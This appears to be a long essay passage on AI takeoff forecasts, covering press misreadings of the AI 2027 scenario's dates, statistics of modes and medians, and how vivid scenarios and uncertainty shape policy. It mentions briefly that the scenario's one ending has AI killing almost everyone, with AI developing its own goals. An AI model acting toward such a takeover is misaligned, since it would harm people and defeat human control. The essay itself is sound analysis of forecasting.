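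Describing the futures as "plausible" lets experts who would never agree on a number sign the same document without claiming to know more than they do. The chapter also explains what is missing, including good evidence on how strongly AI speeds up its own development. But the word doesn't help a minister divide a budget among four futures, and it makes the forecast hard to revise. The evidence in the report stops before December 2025. In the stalling scenario, progress hits its limits after 2025, yet by October 2026 METR thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That should make a stall by 2030 seem less likely, but because the report gives no likelihood for a stall, readers can't tell how much the experts should revise their view.

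## How have published takeoff forecasts been misread?

Numerical forecasts are useful for planning and can be checked, but they can also be misquoted. In January 2026, several news outlets reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed superintelligence back from 2027 to 2034, although neither of the group's two main forecasters had moved his own median for AGI by more than four years. Journalists and the forecasters each caused some of the confusion. The rest arose because a single year can't represent the shape of the forecasts.

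### How 2027 went from a median to a mode

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI comes close to fully automating coding early in 2027 and is superintelligent by that December. In one ending, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months and people survive.

The date in the AI 2027 scenario began as a median but came to stand for a mode, the single most likely year. When the team began its first draft in January 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2027. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved his median to 2028. Eli Lifland's was 2031 by the time the scenario came out. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explained that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and that everyone on the team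 still saw 2027 as the most likely year or close to it.

AI 2027 described its scenario as a "best guess" and "one of many possible futures". Readers could easily take a best guess to be a median, and the authors hadn't given their medians much prominence. On 22 November 2025, they added a note to the front page explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians had been somewhat later.

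### What the newspapers wrote

Five weeks after that note, the AI Futures Project released its new model, which gave later dates than the old one, and the press reported the change. The group then published a correction. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed articles from the Guardian, the Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror, and also identified errors in the Washington Post. Some outlets had implied that the group was once confident about 2027. Some had compared the old mode with a new median or with the new model's output, and some had credited Kokotajlo with results that used Lifland's settings.

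The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly describes 2027 as "the most likely year" for AI to automate coding. But it then reports that the group expects this "in the 2030s, rather than 2027", which compares a mode with a different kind of number. It also quotes Kokotajlo's remark that "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", which should have warned the reporter that 2027 was the wrong starting point. Kokotajlo wrote that in November, before the new model came out, but the article presents it as his explanation of the December update.

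The article's arithmetic is also odd. It mentions a delay of about three years and a new date of 2034 for superintelligence, but 2034 is seven years after 2027. The three-year delay roughly fits Kokotajlo's own view, "around 2030", which the article also quotes. The 2034 date came from the model with Lifland's settings.

The Inc. article is much worse. As reposted in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), it begins by saying that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario, AI isn't superintelligent by April 2027, and people die in only one of the endings, three years later. The article adds that Kokotajlo now "doesn't know if and when AI will destroy humanity", which wrongly implies that he once claimed to know. It also attributes the 2034 date to him. The group's correction of that error didn't list Inc.

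Here is how much the forecasts had really moved, comparing like with like:

| What is compared | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |
| Most likely year, both forecasters | about 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| The newspapers' comparison | 2027, a mode | 2034, a model output | 7 years |

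(The modes in the January column are the ones that Lifland gave AXRP early in 2026.)

The attribution error was mostly the journalists' fault. A note beside the charts on the group's website said that they used Lifland's settings, which were shown first because he was the model's first author. But Kokotajlo is better known, and reporters assumed the numbers were his. The group has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default, which probably helps more than a second note would have.

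Reporters also misjudged why the dates had moved. The Independent explained that AI was progressing more slowly than expected. That was part of the reason, and Kokotajlo had said something similar. But the AI Futures Project attributed the shift mainly to changes in its model, so a headline about mistakes in the forecasters' equations would have been more accurate than one about AI slowing down. With every setting at its median, the model's date for a superhuman coder had moved five years later, and only about 0.6 of those years came from AI taking on longer coding tasks more slowly than the team had predicted.

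None of these articles focused on takeoff. The group wrote its correction about arrival dates because the press had written about them, but its new model also predicted a slower takeoff than the old one. The group considers takeoff at least as important to forecast as arrival dates.

Later articles repeated the errors. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) said that 2027 had never been a certainty but called it a central estimate, which normally means a median or an average. Nine months after the correction, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, on a small AI news site, that Kokotajlo had moved his median "from 2027 to 2034". Both years were wrong, and by then his forecasts had been getting earlier for six months.

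### The most likely takeoff is shorter than the median one

Careful readers also confuse modes and medians. One technical critic of *AI 2027* said that an updated version of its underlying model predicted much later dates than the story did. Lifland replied that the new medians were 2029 and 2030, but that the model still gave a 25 to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. The story could depict one of the most likely years even though the median was later.

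The same thing happens with the length of takeoff. Suppose a forecaster's median is three years, and she thinks takeoff is as likely to last three times that long as a third that long. A common curve for this kind of uncertainty is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, sets the width of the forecast and is 1 in this example.

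This forecaster gives a 36% chance to a takeoff of one to three years, and another 36% to a takeoff of three to nine years. The first 36% is squeezed into two years and the second is spread over six, so each year in the earlier stretch gets three times as much probability on average. The curve therefore peaks well before the median:

mode = median × e^(−σ²) = 3 × 0.37 ≈ 1.1 years

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = 3 × 1.65 ≈ 4.9 years

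middle 80% = median × e^(±1.28σ) ≈ 0.8 to 10.8 years

A forecaster could truthfully tell one reporter that takeoff will most likely take about a year, another that it has a 50% chance of taking less than three years, and a third that it will take about five years on average. If the reporters compared these answers, they might think she had changed her mind twice.

The mode is the most misleading of the three. There is an 84% chance that takeoff will last longer than its "most likely" length, so someone who heard only "about a year" would probably conclude that the forecast had failed.

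The gap grows as the forecaster becomes less certain:

| σ | Mode | Median | Mean | Middle 80% | Chance of exceeding the mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.3 years | 3 years | 3.4 years | 1.6–5.7 years | 69% |
| 1 | 1.1 years | 3 years | 4.9 years | 0.8–10.8 years | 84% |
| 1.5 | 4 months | 3 years | 9.2 years | 0.4–20.5 years | 93% |

A forecaster who moves from the first row to the last has only become less sure. But a newspaper could report that the most likely takeoff length had shrunk from more than two years to four months, or that the average had nearly tripled. In the last row, the most likely length falls outside the middle 80% of the forecast.

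Subtracting one median date from another can also mislead readers, because the median of a sum is not generally the sum of the medians. Suppose that an Automated Coder (AC) is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 6 years away, and that takeoff is then equally likely to last 1, 2 or 6 years. Both medians are two years. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, so the median total is seven. A reader who knew only the median dates for AC and for the end of takeoff would subtract two from seven and get a takeoff of five years, when the median takeoff is two.

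Lifland told AXRP that his median date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) was three years after his median date for AC, but that his median estimate of the time between them was only about 1.25 years. A reader who subtracted one published date from the other would have got a takeoff more than twice as long as he estimated.

The same example explains the number that newspapers took from the group's website. If you set each stage to its median, the total is four years (2 + 2), although half of the possible totals are seven years or more. The website showed the model's output with every setting at its median, which the group warns can differ a lot from the median of its simulations. The newspapers had therefore compared a mode with a number that wasn't quite a median.

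Better reporting wouldn't have fixed this. A year fits naturally in a headline, and three or four different years can each accurately summarise the same lopsided forecast. Forecasters can at least state the median length of takeoff directly, so that readers don't have to subtract one date from another.

### Later, then earlier

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 that August, and then to December 2030 in January 2026, a shift of about two and a half years in nine months. A reader who expected the trend to continue would have concluded that AGI was getting further away.

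The psychologists Hohle and Teigen found that when people learn an expert has revised a forecast, they tend to expect the next revision to go in the same direction. They call this the trend effect. A change from 2028 to 2030 can then lead readers to expect an even later date next time, whereas a forecaster who had said 2030 all along would just seem to believe in 2030.

In principle, readers shouldn't be able to predict a good forecaster's next revision. If Lifland had known in November 2025 that he would say 2037 by spring, he should have said 2037 in November. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project announced in a post subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" that his median for an Automated Coder (AC) had instead moved earlier, from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They had seen faster progress on coding tasks than they expected,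 and Kokotajlo had also reduced the length of task he thought an AI must be able to complete to count as an AC.

Real forecasters don't always meet this standard, so readers have some reason to expect further revisions in the same direction. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's private information led him to expect that his next update would be towards earlier dates. He left his median unchanged, and the next update did go that way. After METR's report on Anthropic, Mowshowitz complained that many people were only then making changes they should have made months before. If people usually react too little to news, their successive revisions will tend to go in the same direction.

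In December, Kokotajlo said he would take it as evidence for earlier dates if AI companies' revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and as evidence for later dates if it only doubled. This should weaken the trend effect, because readers who know it have a reason to watch revenue instead of the direction of his last revision.

Old forecasts also stay in circulation. AXRP published its interview with Lifland on 3 August 2026 but had recorded it before the April update, so listeners heard him give 2032 as his median for AC. Thirteen days later he published a new median of January 2030. He had warned in the interview that his dates might already be too late and said where to find the current ones. That warning can be missing from a transcript or short quotation, so it helps to put the month of the forecast in the same sentence as the number: "As of August 2026, I'd say January 2030."

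The group has also changed its headline milestone, from a superhuman coder in *AI 2027* to AC in December 2025 and a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in November 2026. It had good reasons for defining each of these, but a journalist who wants to know whether the forecast date has moved first has to check whether the old and new dates refer to the same milestone.

### What the forecasters left unclear

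Until August 2026, readers couldn't tell whether the AI Futures Project's dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown. The dates could have been estimates of when a milestone will actually arrive, including the chance that governments or companies delay it, or of when it would arrive if everyone went as fast as technically possible. The group admitted that it had not been very clear about this. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but the team hadn't thought much about the question, and some of its members "were explicitly assuming the opposite". It decided that all its future forecasts would assume no slowdown.

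The difference can be large. Suppose someone gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown big enough to prevent that. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60%, or 45%, which makes SAR in 2027 less likely than not. Some of the change in the group's dates between April and August could also come from the new assumption rather than from news about AI, and readers can't tell how much.

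An unstated condition also makes a forecast hard to score. If a new law delays the milestone, a forecaster who never mentioned slowdowns can excuse the miss afterwards by saying the forecast assumed no such law.

Only the forecasters are to blame for this, since journalists couldn't have reported a condition that the forecasters hadn't agreed on. Stating the condition matters more for takeoff than for most forecasts because people may use a takeoff forecast to argue for a slowdown, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues do. If they succeed, their dates should turn out to be wrong, so they need to say that in advance.

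After *AI 2027* came out, its team posted a misleading graph on Twitter of how quickly AI would progress to longer coding tasks. A critic who writes as titotal examined the model and found that the curve didn't represent the model's output. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed. The curve wasn't close to typical even among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, as in the story. The two apologised, promised to do better, and awarded titotal $500 for this and other corrections.

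They didn't accept titotal's wider case against the model. Lifland told AXRP that some of the criticisms were good and had led to changes, but that titotal had been too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model, so the criticism of the technical details probably mattered more than he first expected.

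A curve drawn near real measurements looks like a result, and few people who saw this one on Twitter would have checked whether it came from the model. A later apology in a discussion thread would have reached hardly any of them. The team could instead have drawn twenty simulations chosen at random, which would have looked messier but shown viewers how much the runs differed.

### "Will happen in 2027 after all"

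In November 2026, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published a forecast titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the post itself, they forecast more carefully that SAR will "likely" arrive in 2027, provided there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They add that they wrote the post quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that these would change the main conclusions.

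The title leaves out the condition and the probability, and "looks like" is only a weak hedge. The group's lowest estimate of the chance that AI matches top experts before 2028 was just 35%. "After All" is also misleading because it suggests that the group had predicted 2027, abandoned that prediction and then returned to it. Ten months earlier, the group had asked newspapers to stop telling roughly that story.

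Nine days later, the headline on Croxton's news report was that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Superintelligence is a much higher milestone than SAR, so the headline isn't a substitute for the forecast. But readers could at least see from "may" and "as soon as" that it could also come later, so this headline conveyed the uncertainty better than the forecasters' own headline did.

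Sympathetic and well-informed people shorten forecasts in the same way. Patel reported that Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029, then wrote a few paragraphs later that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". Patel had turned a chance somewhat above 50%, spread over two years, into an expectation for the first year.

Mowshowitz thought an SAR in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not, and worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence that year as the baseline scenario instead of one possibility. It's hard to know how much the title contributed to this, since METR's findings were alarming on their own. But the authors controlled the title, and they knew from January how people would quote them. They could have called the paper "We Now Expect Automated AI Research in 2027 Unless Companies Slow Down", which is only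 one word longer than the title they used.

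## Does a vivid scenario win attention at the cost of accuracy?

Scientists who warn the public face what the climate scientist Stephen Schneider (1996) called a "double ethical bind". To be honest, they must include every doubt and caveat. But they also need media coverage to help prevent a disaster, so they "offer up scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. Schneider told *Discover* in 1989 that no formula could solve this and that each scientist had to choose a balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

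Critics usually left out that sentence and presented the rest as a defence of exaggeration. The economist Julian Simon even credited Schneider with the advice that scientists "should consider stretching the truth", which he had never given. Schneider replied that he had been complaining about soundbites and had suggested two remedies. Scientists could use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and they could publish at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who heard the short version could look up the caveats. The second remedy has limits, since Schneider's full interview was in print all along and people still quoted only part of it.

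*AI 2027* put a panel of numbers beside its story and included long technical supplements, much as Schneider recommended. So far, telling a story has reduced the forecast's accuracy less than one might expect. The greater danger is that readers will believe a vivid story more firmly than its authors do.

### What a story can do

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a detailed scenario partly because they found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague". Eli Lifland told AXRP that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what one would look like. A concrete story gives critics particular events to dispute.

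Writing a scenario also tests the writers' thinking. The team tried to write a happy ending that would still work if making AI safe took much longer than two or three months. They couldn't think of political events that seemed realistic and allowed enough time. They would not have found this problem by giving a probability distribution for the length of takeoff.

The story reached far more people than technical forecasts usually do. AI Futures Project (2025) counted about a million unique visitors to the website. 80,000 Hours (2025), a charity that gives career advice, made a video of the scenario and expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. It had 8.9 million by that December, and 80,000 Hours later reported more than 10 million. The charity thought the video did well partly because people keep watching a story to find out what happens. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change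 the ending* (2026), US Vice President JD Vance had read the scenario. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote only that Vance "claims to have read it" in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*.

We know much less about what this attention achieved. Viewers watched 29% of the video on average, or about nine minutes each, so many of them missed the ending. 80,000 Hours said it had no good data on who was watching or whether the video changed what they did. It guessed that an hour of viewing was between 1/300 and 1/3 as valuable as an hour spent reading its website.

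The video may also have misled viewers about how widely experts shared the scenario's assumptions. A commenter on *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context’s first two* objected that the video implied most AI experts shared those assumptions. In a 2025 survey, 76% of experts thought existing approaches were unlikely to lead to AGI. The experts could have been wrong, but viewers should still have heard that most of them disagreed.

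### How the predictions have held up

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared their story with events. These are some of their results, with a later one added by Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*:

| Predicted in *AI 2027* | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 85% on a coding test, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
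| OpenAI revenue of $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion AI company in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that the measurable quantities had moved at 65% of the predicted pace overall. Their preliminary figure in July was 75%, and in August the group put it at 70 to 90%. They judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but often fail in practice.

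To see what such a grade means for dates, take the 33 months between the story's publication and its arrival at superintelligence. At 65% of the pace, these would take 51 months and end in mid-2029. At 90%, they would take 37 months and end in spring 2028. (In February the authors expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, and their adjusted takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.)

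The grade depends on debatable choices. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raised the February figure from about 65% to at least 75%. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete was growing at 104% of the pace predicted in a typical run of the team's old model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the faulty graph they had published. The AI Futures Project also said it had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025, which arguably made its later predictions look worse than they were.

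The authors assessed their own work, but they also made bets that other people will judge. One critic bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which had foreseen sweeping controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the critic wins $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, so the bet made sense for him only if he was at least 89% confident. The team wanted more bets but found that most offers depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. People disagree mostly about that one prediction, even though a scenario may contain hundreds of others they can check.

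More sober forecasters did worse over the same period. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, although progress was somewhat slower than it predicted.

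This is good evidence that a detailed story can be reasonably accurate. The grades cover the run-up to takeoff, so they provide little evidence about whether the year in the title is right.

### Why detail persuades

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen. People often judge that they are, an error Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one experiment, they questioned 115 professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, although every future that fits the second description also fits the first.

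The invasion made the break in relations easier to believe because it supplied a cause. *AI 2027* supplies causes throughout. In its scenario, China steals the leading company's AI, the race gets closer, the company hands more research to AI, and superintelligence follows within the year. Someone who doubts the bare claim "takeoff will last about a year" may find it convincing after reading that sequence.

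Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance that all ten happen is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11%.

A reader who found every page plausible would probably guess a much higher number. But the steps in a takeoff story aren't independent, because fast progress at one stage makes fast progress at the next more likely. If the first of ten steps has an 80% chance, and each later one has a 95% chance if the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8 × 0.95⁹, or about 50%. A critic who multiplies ten probabilities as if the steps were independent can therefore make a story look much less likely than it is.

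Any detailed account of the next three years is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so a low probability for the exact story isn't a serious objection. Lifland told AXRP that he gave perhaps 10 or 20% to the particular goals the AI develops in the story, but those goals could be wrong and the speed of takeoff still right. Readers need to know how likely events are to move about that fast, and they can't learn that from the story alone.

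Authors also can't solve the problem by choosing the most likely event at every step. Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, so a cautious author would leave it out. Over 33 months, though, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³³, or 63%, so the author's story would be calmer than most real futures. Lifland suspected that *AI 2027* should have included more strange events, though each would have given critics something else to call far-fetched.

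A vivid story might even have made some readers more accurate. If the public expected too little progress, as Todd found, then a story that raised their expectations moved them in the right direction. But a vivid story that was wrong would have influenced them just as much.

### Was 2027 a fair choice?

The reader who asked Toby Ord how to discuss forecasts with friends also questioned the year in the title. The two main forecasters' medians were 2028 and 2031, so the reader thought 2029 or 2030 would have been a more natural choice and found using the most likely year "a bit disingenuous". In the reader's view, if 2027 passed quietly, many people would call the authors idiots and ignore everything else they said.

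One of the scenario's co-authors replied that using the most likely year was fine if it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the team was open about it. The story was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, not a compromise among the team. The co-author conceded that it would have been reasonable to push for a year between the two, and said the team hadn't explicitly chosen 2027 because it would spread well.

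Another participant compared the story to a project plan. Someone may expect a job to take six months but, when asked to list the steps, describe only four months of work. The other two months allow for delays, including ones nobody can name in advance. Likewise, a step-by-step story of takeoff is likely to be too fast, because it is hard to write a scene about an unforeseen problem.

The co-author's rule is a useful test, and *AI 2027* seems to pass its first half. In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, one of the scenario's authors placed it at roughly his 80th percentile for aggressiveness, so he gave about a one-in-five chance to progress at least that fast. The scenario did less well on openness, because the note explaining that 2027 was a mode came more than seven months after publication.

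The rule is harder to satisfy for the length of takeoff. In the earlier lognormal example, the most likely length was at the 16th percentile when σ was 1, which barely passes, and at the 7th when σ was 1.5, which fails.

One commenter still favored the early date, arguing that it is prudent to warn about a serious risk that could arrive much sooner than people expect, even if it probably won't. That is a good reason to write a fast scenario, but its authors need to call it a warning about an early possibility. *AI 2027* presented its scenario as a best guess.

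### Storylines and "business as usual"

Climate scientists have argued both sides of this problem. In *Storylines* (2018), Theodore Shepherd and colleagues defended stories without probabilities. They defined a storyline as a physically self-consistent account of past events or plausible future ones, and deliberately did not estimate its likelihood. For example, a port authority can work out which pumps would fail if a storm from its records struck when the sea was half a metre higher, without knowing the odds of that storm.

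Shepherd's group gave several reasons for working this way. People respond to events more readily than to probabilities. Planners can start from a weak point, such as the pumps, and ask what combination of weather and other problems would overwhelm it. Exploring the edge of what is plausible guards against surprise, and the method avoids false precision when no one can justify a number.

Takeoff stories work well for finding gaps in preparation. A ministry can ask what it would need to know within a month if a company's AI began improving itself rapidly, and discover that nobody is responsible for finding out. The AI Futures Project has run about 35 exercises in which companies and policymakers act out such a scenario. But the storyline method rules out less for AI than for climate, because climate storylines have to obey well-tested physics, while people can't agree on which takeoff stories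 are plausible.

The history of RCP8.5 shows the risk of presenting a scenario without its probability. It was one of four standard pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2011, named for the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre that it reaches by 2100. It was near the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. Many studies and news reports nonetheless called it "business as usual", which made a high-end case sound like the default.

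In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to treating RCP8.5, a high-emissions climate scenario, as business as usual. It required coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, while policies at the time pointed to warming of around 3 °C, far less than the scenario produced. They worried that exaggerating the likely outcome made the problem look hopeless. They still wanted scientists to study extreme warming, partly because natural feedbacks could make a given level of emissions more harmful than expected, and they wanted scenarios to include some indication of their likelihood.

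Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They reported that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 had matched it within 1%, and considered it the best match for current policies until mid-century. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match relied on uncertain estimates of land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions in energy forecasts were well below the scenario's. Schwalm's group replied that RCP8.5 remained useful for planning over the next few decades.

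Hausfather and Peters had the stronger case about whether to call the scenario "business as usual". Fifteen years of totals similar to the scenario's can't show whether coal use will quintuple by 2100, just as the first two doublings of AI progress can't show whether the tenth will take weeks or years. Schwalm's group had a reasonable case for keeping the scenario in use, but it could be used without that label.

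Something similar could happen to *AI 2027*. One of its authors put it around the 80th percentile for speed, but many people already treat it as the forecast. If authors don't give a probability, readers will supply their own, and a story's label may influence them more than its contents.

### Remedies

One remedy is to publish several stories together. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, did this in *The future of AI*, which has five scenarios with two endings each. CFG sorted the scenarios by whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one dominant actor or many control the most advanced AI, and it asked outside experts to comment on the drafts. Each story starts with its assumptions, so readers can see what would have to go right or wrong for it to happen. In the "Plateau" scenario, for instance, AI companies run short of good data and progress has flattened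 by late 2026. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace is strong evidence against that scenario.

Presenting five stories makes it hard to mistake any one of them for the forecast, but readers may assume that all five are equally likely. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that people assigning probabilities to a list of possibilities lean towards equal shares, so splitting one possibility into two can raise its total probability. Ten endings are also a lot to follow for an audience that spent nine minutes on the *AI 2027* video.

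A second remedy is to publish one story with its probability. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, comes close. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, and gives this plan "or something like it" a 5 to 20% chance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The estimate needs to include similar plans because the chance of the exact story is close to zero. For a takeoff story, the useful number is the chance that takeoff is at least as fast as the story describes.

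Tversky and Kahneman's work suggests expressing a scenario's probability as a count out of 100. In a problem about heart attacks, 65% of students who estimated percentages committed the conjunction fallacy, compared with 25% of those who estimated how many men out of 100 fitted each description. An author could write, "If we could watch 100 possible futures, I'd expect AI to advance at least this fast in about 20 of them." The experiment used a single short question, so the effect might be weaker after an hour of gripping fiction.

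The remaining option is to tell a second story in which takeoff happens at a different speed. *AI 2027* has two endings, but both follow the same explosive progress during 2027. Its writers told AXRP that they included both partly because a single ending might have made them look too confident. The endings convey uncertainty about whether people survive a fast takeoff, but not about whether takeoff is fast. *AI 2040* is slower only because governments intervene.

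This remedy has some experimental support. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman reported in 1995 that people who explained why an outcome might happen then judged it more likely, and that also explaining a plausible alternative reduced this bias. An implausible alternative didn't help, so the slow story has to be as well made as the fast one. But their participants wrote the explanations themselves, and reading two finished stories may have less effect. None of these experiments used takeoff scenarios, and nobody seems to have tested whether any of the three remedies would help readers of *AI 2027* judge takeoff speed better.

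Pairing the fast-takeoff story with a slow one seems the most promising approach, provided readers see the odds of each. Lifland told AXRP that his median time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years and his 80th percentile was about ten. He found slow takeoffs harder to analyse, and less pressing because people would have time to respond. But the slow story could share every scene with the fast one until AI automates coding, and then follow researchers as they wait for chips and run out of easy ideas. The writer could state on the first page that Lifland expected about 50 takeoffs in 100 to finish within two years, and about 20 to take longer than ten.

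## Does wide uncertainty justify waiting?

An official who hears that takeoff could last six months or thirty years may decide to wait until forecasters know more. Waiting is reasonable for measures that could still be finished after a takeoff begins, but it is a mistake for measures that take longer to set up than a fast takeoff would last. Opponents of climate policy also used uncertainty as a reason to wait, and the replies to them apply partly to AI.

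### "Could not be sure"

In *SCAMming environmental policy*, the sociologist William Freudenburg uses two US decisions from December 2004 to show that a decision often depends less on what an agency knows than on what it assumes when it doesn't know. On 21 December, a federal task force recommended that importing prescription drugs from Canada stay illegal, because it "could not be sure" the drugs would be safe. The next day, the Forest Service decided it could not be sure that logging would harm the environment, and dropped the requirement for environmental impact statements in its forest plans.

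Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson (2008) argue in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)* that industries sometimes demand certainty as a deliberate tactic against regulation. Science mostly provides probabilities, so if regulators may act only on proof, their opponents can defeat most rules or delay them for decades while the risky activity continues.

The best-known example is a memo by the Republican pollster Frank Luntz. He advised politicians to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue", because voters believed scientists disagreed about global warming and would change their own views if they learned otherwise. In Frontline's *Frank Luntz*, an interview recorded in 2006, he confirmed that he wrote this, but said that the science had been uncertain in the late 1990s and that he would no longer include the passage. According to Pancost and Lewandowsky's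 *Climate 'uncertainty' is no excuse for climate inaction*, Owen Paterson, a former British environment minister, later cited "considerable uncertainty" in a speech calling for Britain to scrap its climate targets.

Many people who stress the uncertainty about takeoff do so sincerely. Naam, for instance, has a substantive argument about how strongly AI improves AI. But companies' research continues while officials wait. Someone who demands proof of danger before any safeguard, but no proof of safety before companies automate more of their research, is assuming that the research is safe.

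### When more uncertainty means more harm

Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues went further in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (2014), arguing that greater uncertainty about warming is a reason for more concern. Their argument depends on harm being convex, which means it rises faster than warming does, so that the fifth degree does more damage than the second.

Suppose harm is the square of the warming. If we know that warming will be 3 degrees, the harm is 9. If there is an even chance of 1 degree or 5, the average warming is still 3, but the average harm is

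(1² + 5²) / 2 = (1 + 25) / 2 = 13.

The bad case adds 16 to the harm, and the good case removes only 8. For squared harm there is a simple general formula:

expected harm = mean² + variance

Here the variance is 4, because both outcomes lie 2 degrees from the mean, and 9 + 4 = 13.

Lewandowsky and colleagues simulated this with a lopsided distribution of climate sensitivity, keeping its mean at about 3 °C. Increasing the standard deviation from about 0.5 °C to about 2.5 °C raised the average harm from 9.27 to 14.83. It also raised the chance of a mild outcome, with sensitivity below 2 °C, from about 1% to 42.5%, while the chance of sensitivity above 5 °C rose from 0.06% to 14.5%. A campaigner on either side could quote only one of these changes. The average harm rose because the severe outcomes did so much more damage than the mild ones.

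They found the same pattern in flood protection. If planners are certain the sea will rise by half a metre, they need to raise dikes by half a metre to keep the flood risk constant. If they expect the same rise but the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.36 m, they need to raise the dikes by about a metre.

The argument can carry over to takeoff. Suppose harm is proportional to speed, measured as one divided by the length of takeoff in years. A takeoff that certainly lasts three years does 0.33 units of harm. If takeoff is equally likely to last one year or five, the average length is still three years, but the expected harm is (1 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.6 units.

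The result depends on the average staying the same as the spread grows. In the warming example, an even chance of 0 or 4 degrees gives an expected harm of 8, which is less than the original 9. Someone who becomes less sure about takeoff speed because of new reasons to expect a slow takeoff may therefore expect less harm.

It also fails if harm levels off. If harm in the warming example can't exceed 10, the even chance of 1 or 5 degrees gives an expected harm of (1 + 10) / 2, or 5.5. This matters for AI because some feared outcomes, such as human extinction, can't get worse. Imagine that any takeoff shorter than two years ends in disaster and that people can manage any longer one. A forecaster who was sure of three years and now sees an even chance of one or five should be more worried, because the risk has risen from zero to 50%. But a forecaster who was sure of eighteen months and now sees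 an even chance of six months or two and a half years has some reason for hope, because the risk has fallen from 100% to 50%.

Even where expected harm does rise, a particular policy is worthwhile only if it reduces that harm by more than the policy costs.

### Imagined disasters and real costs

Reasoning that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can be abused, because anyone can imagine a worse outcome. A 30% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 30. If someone claims a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion, the expected loss is 1,000, which seems to imply that the government should drop everything else to address it. Someone else can then claim a smaller chance of an even larger loss.

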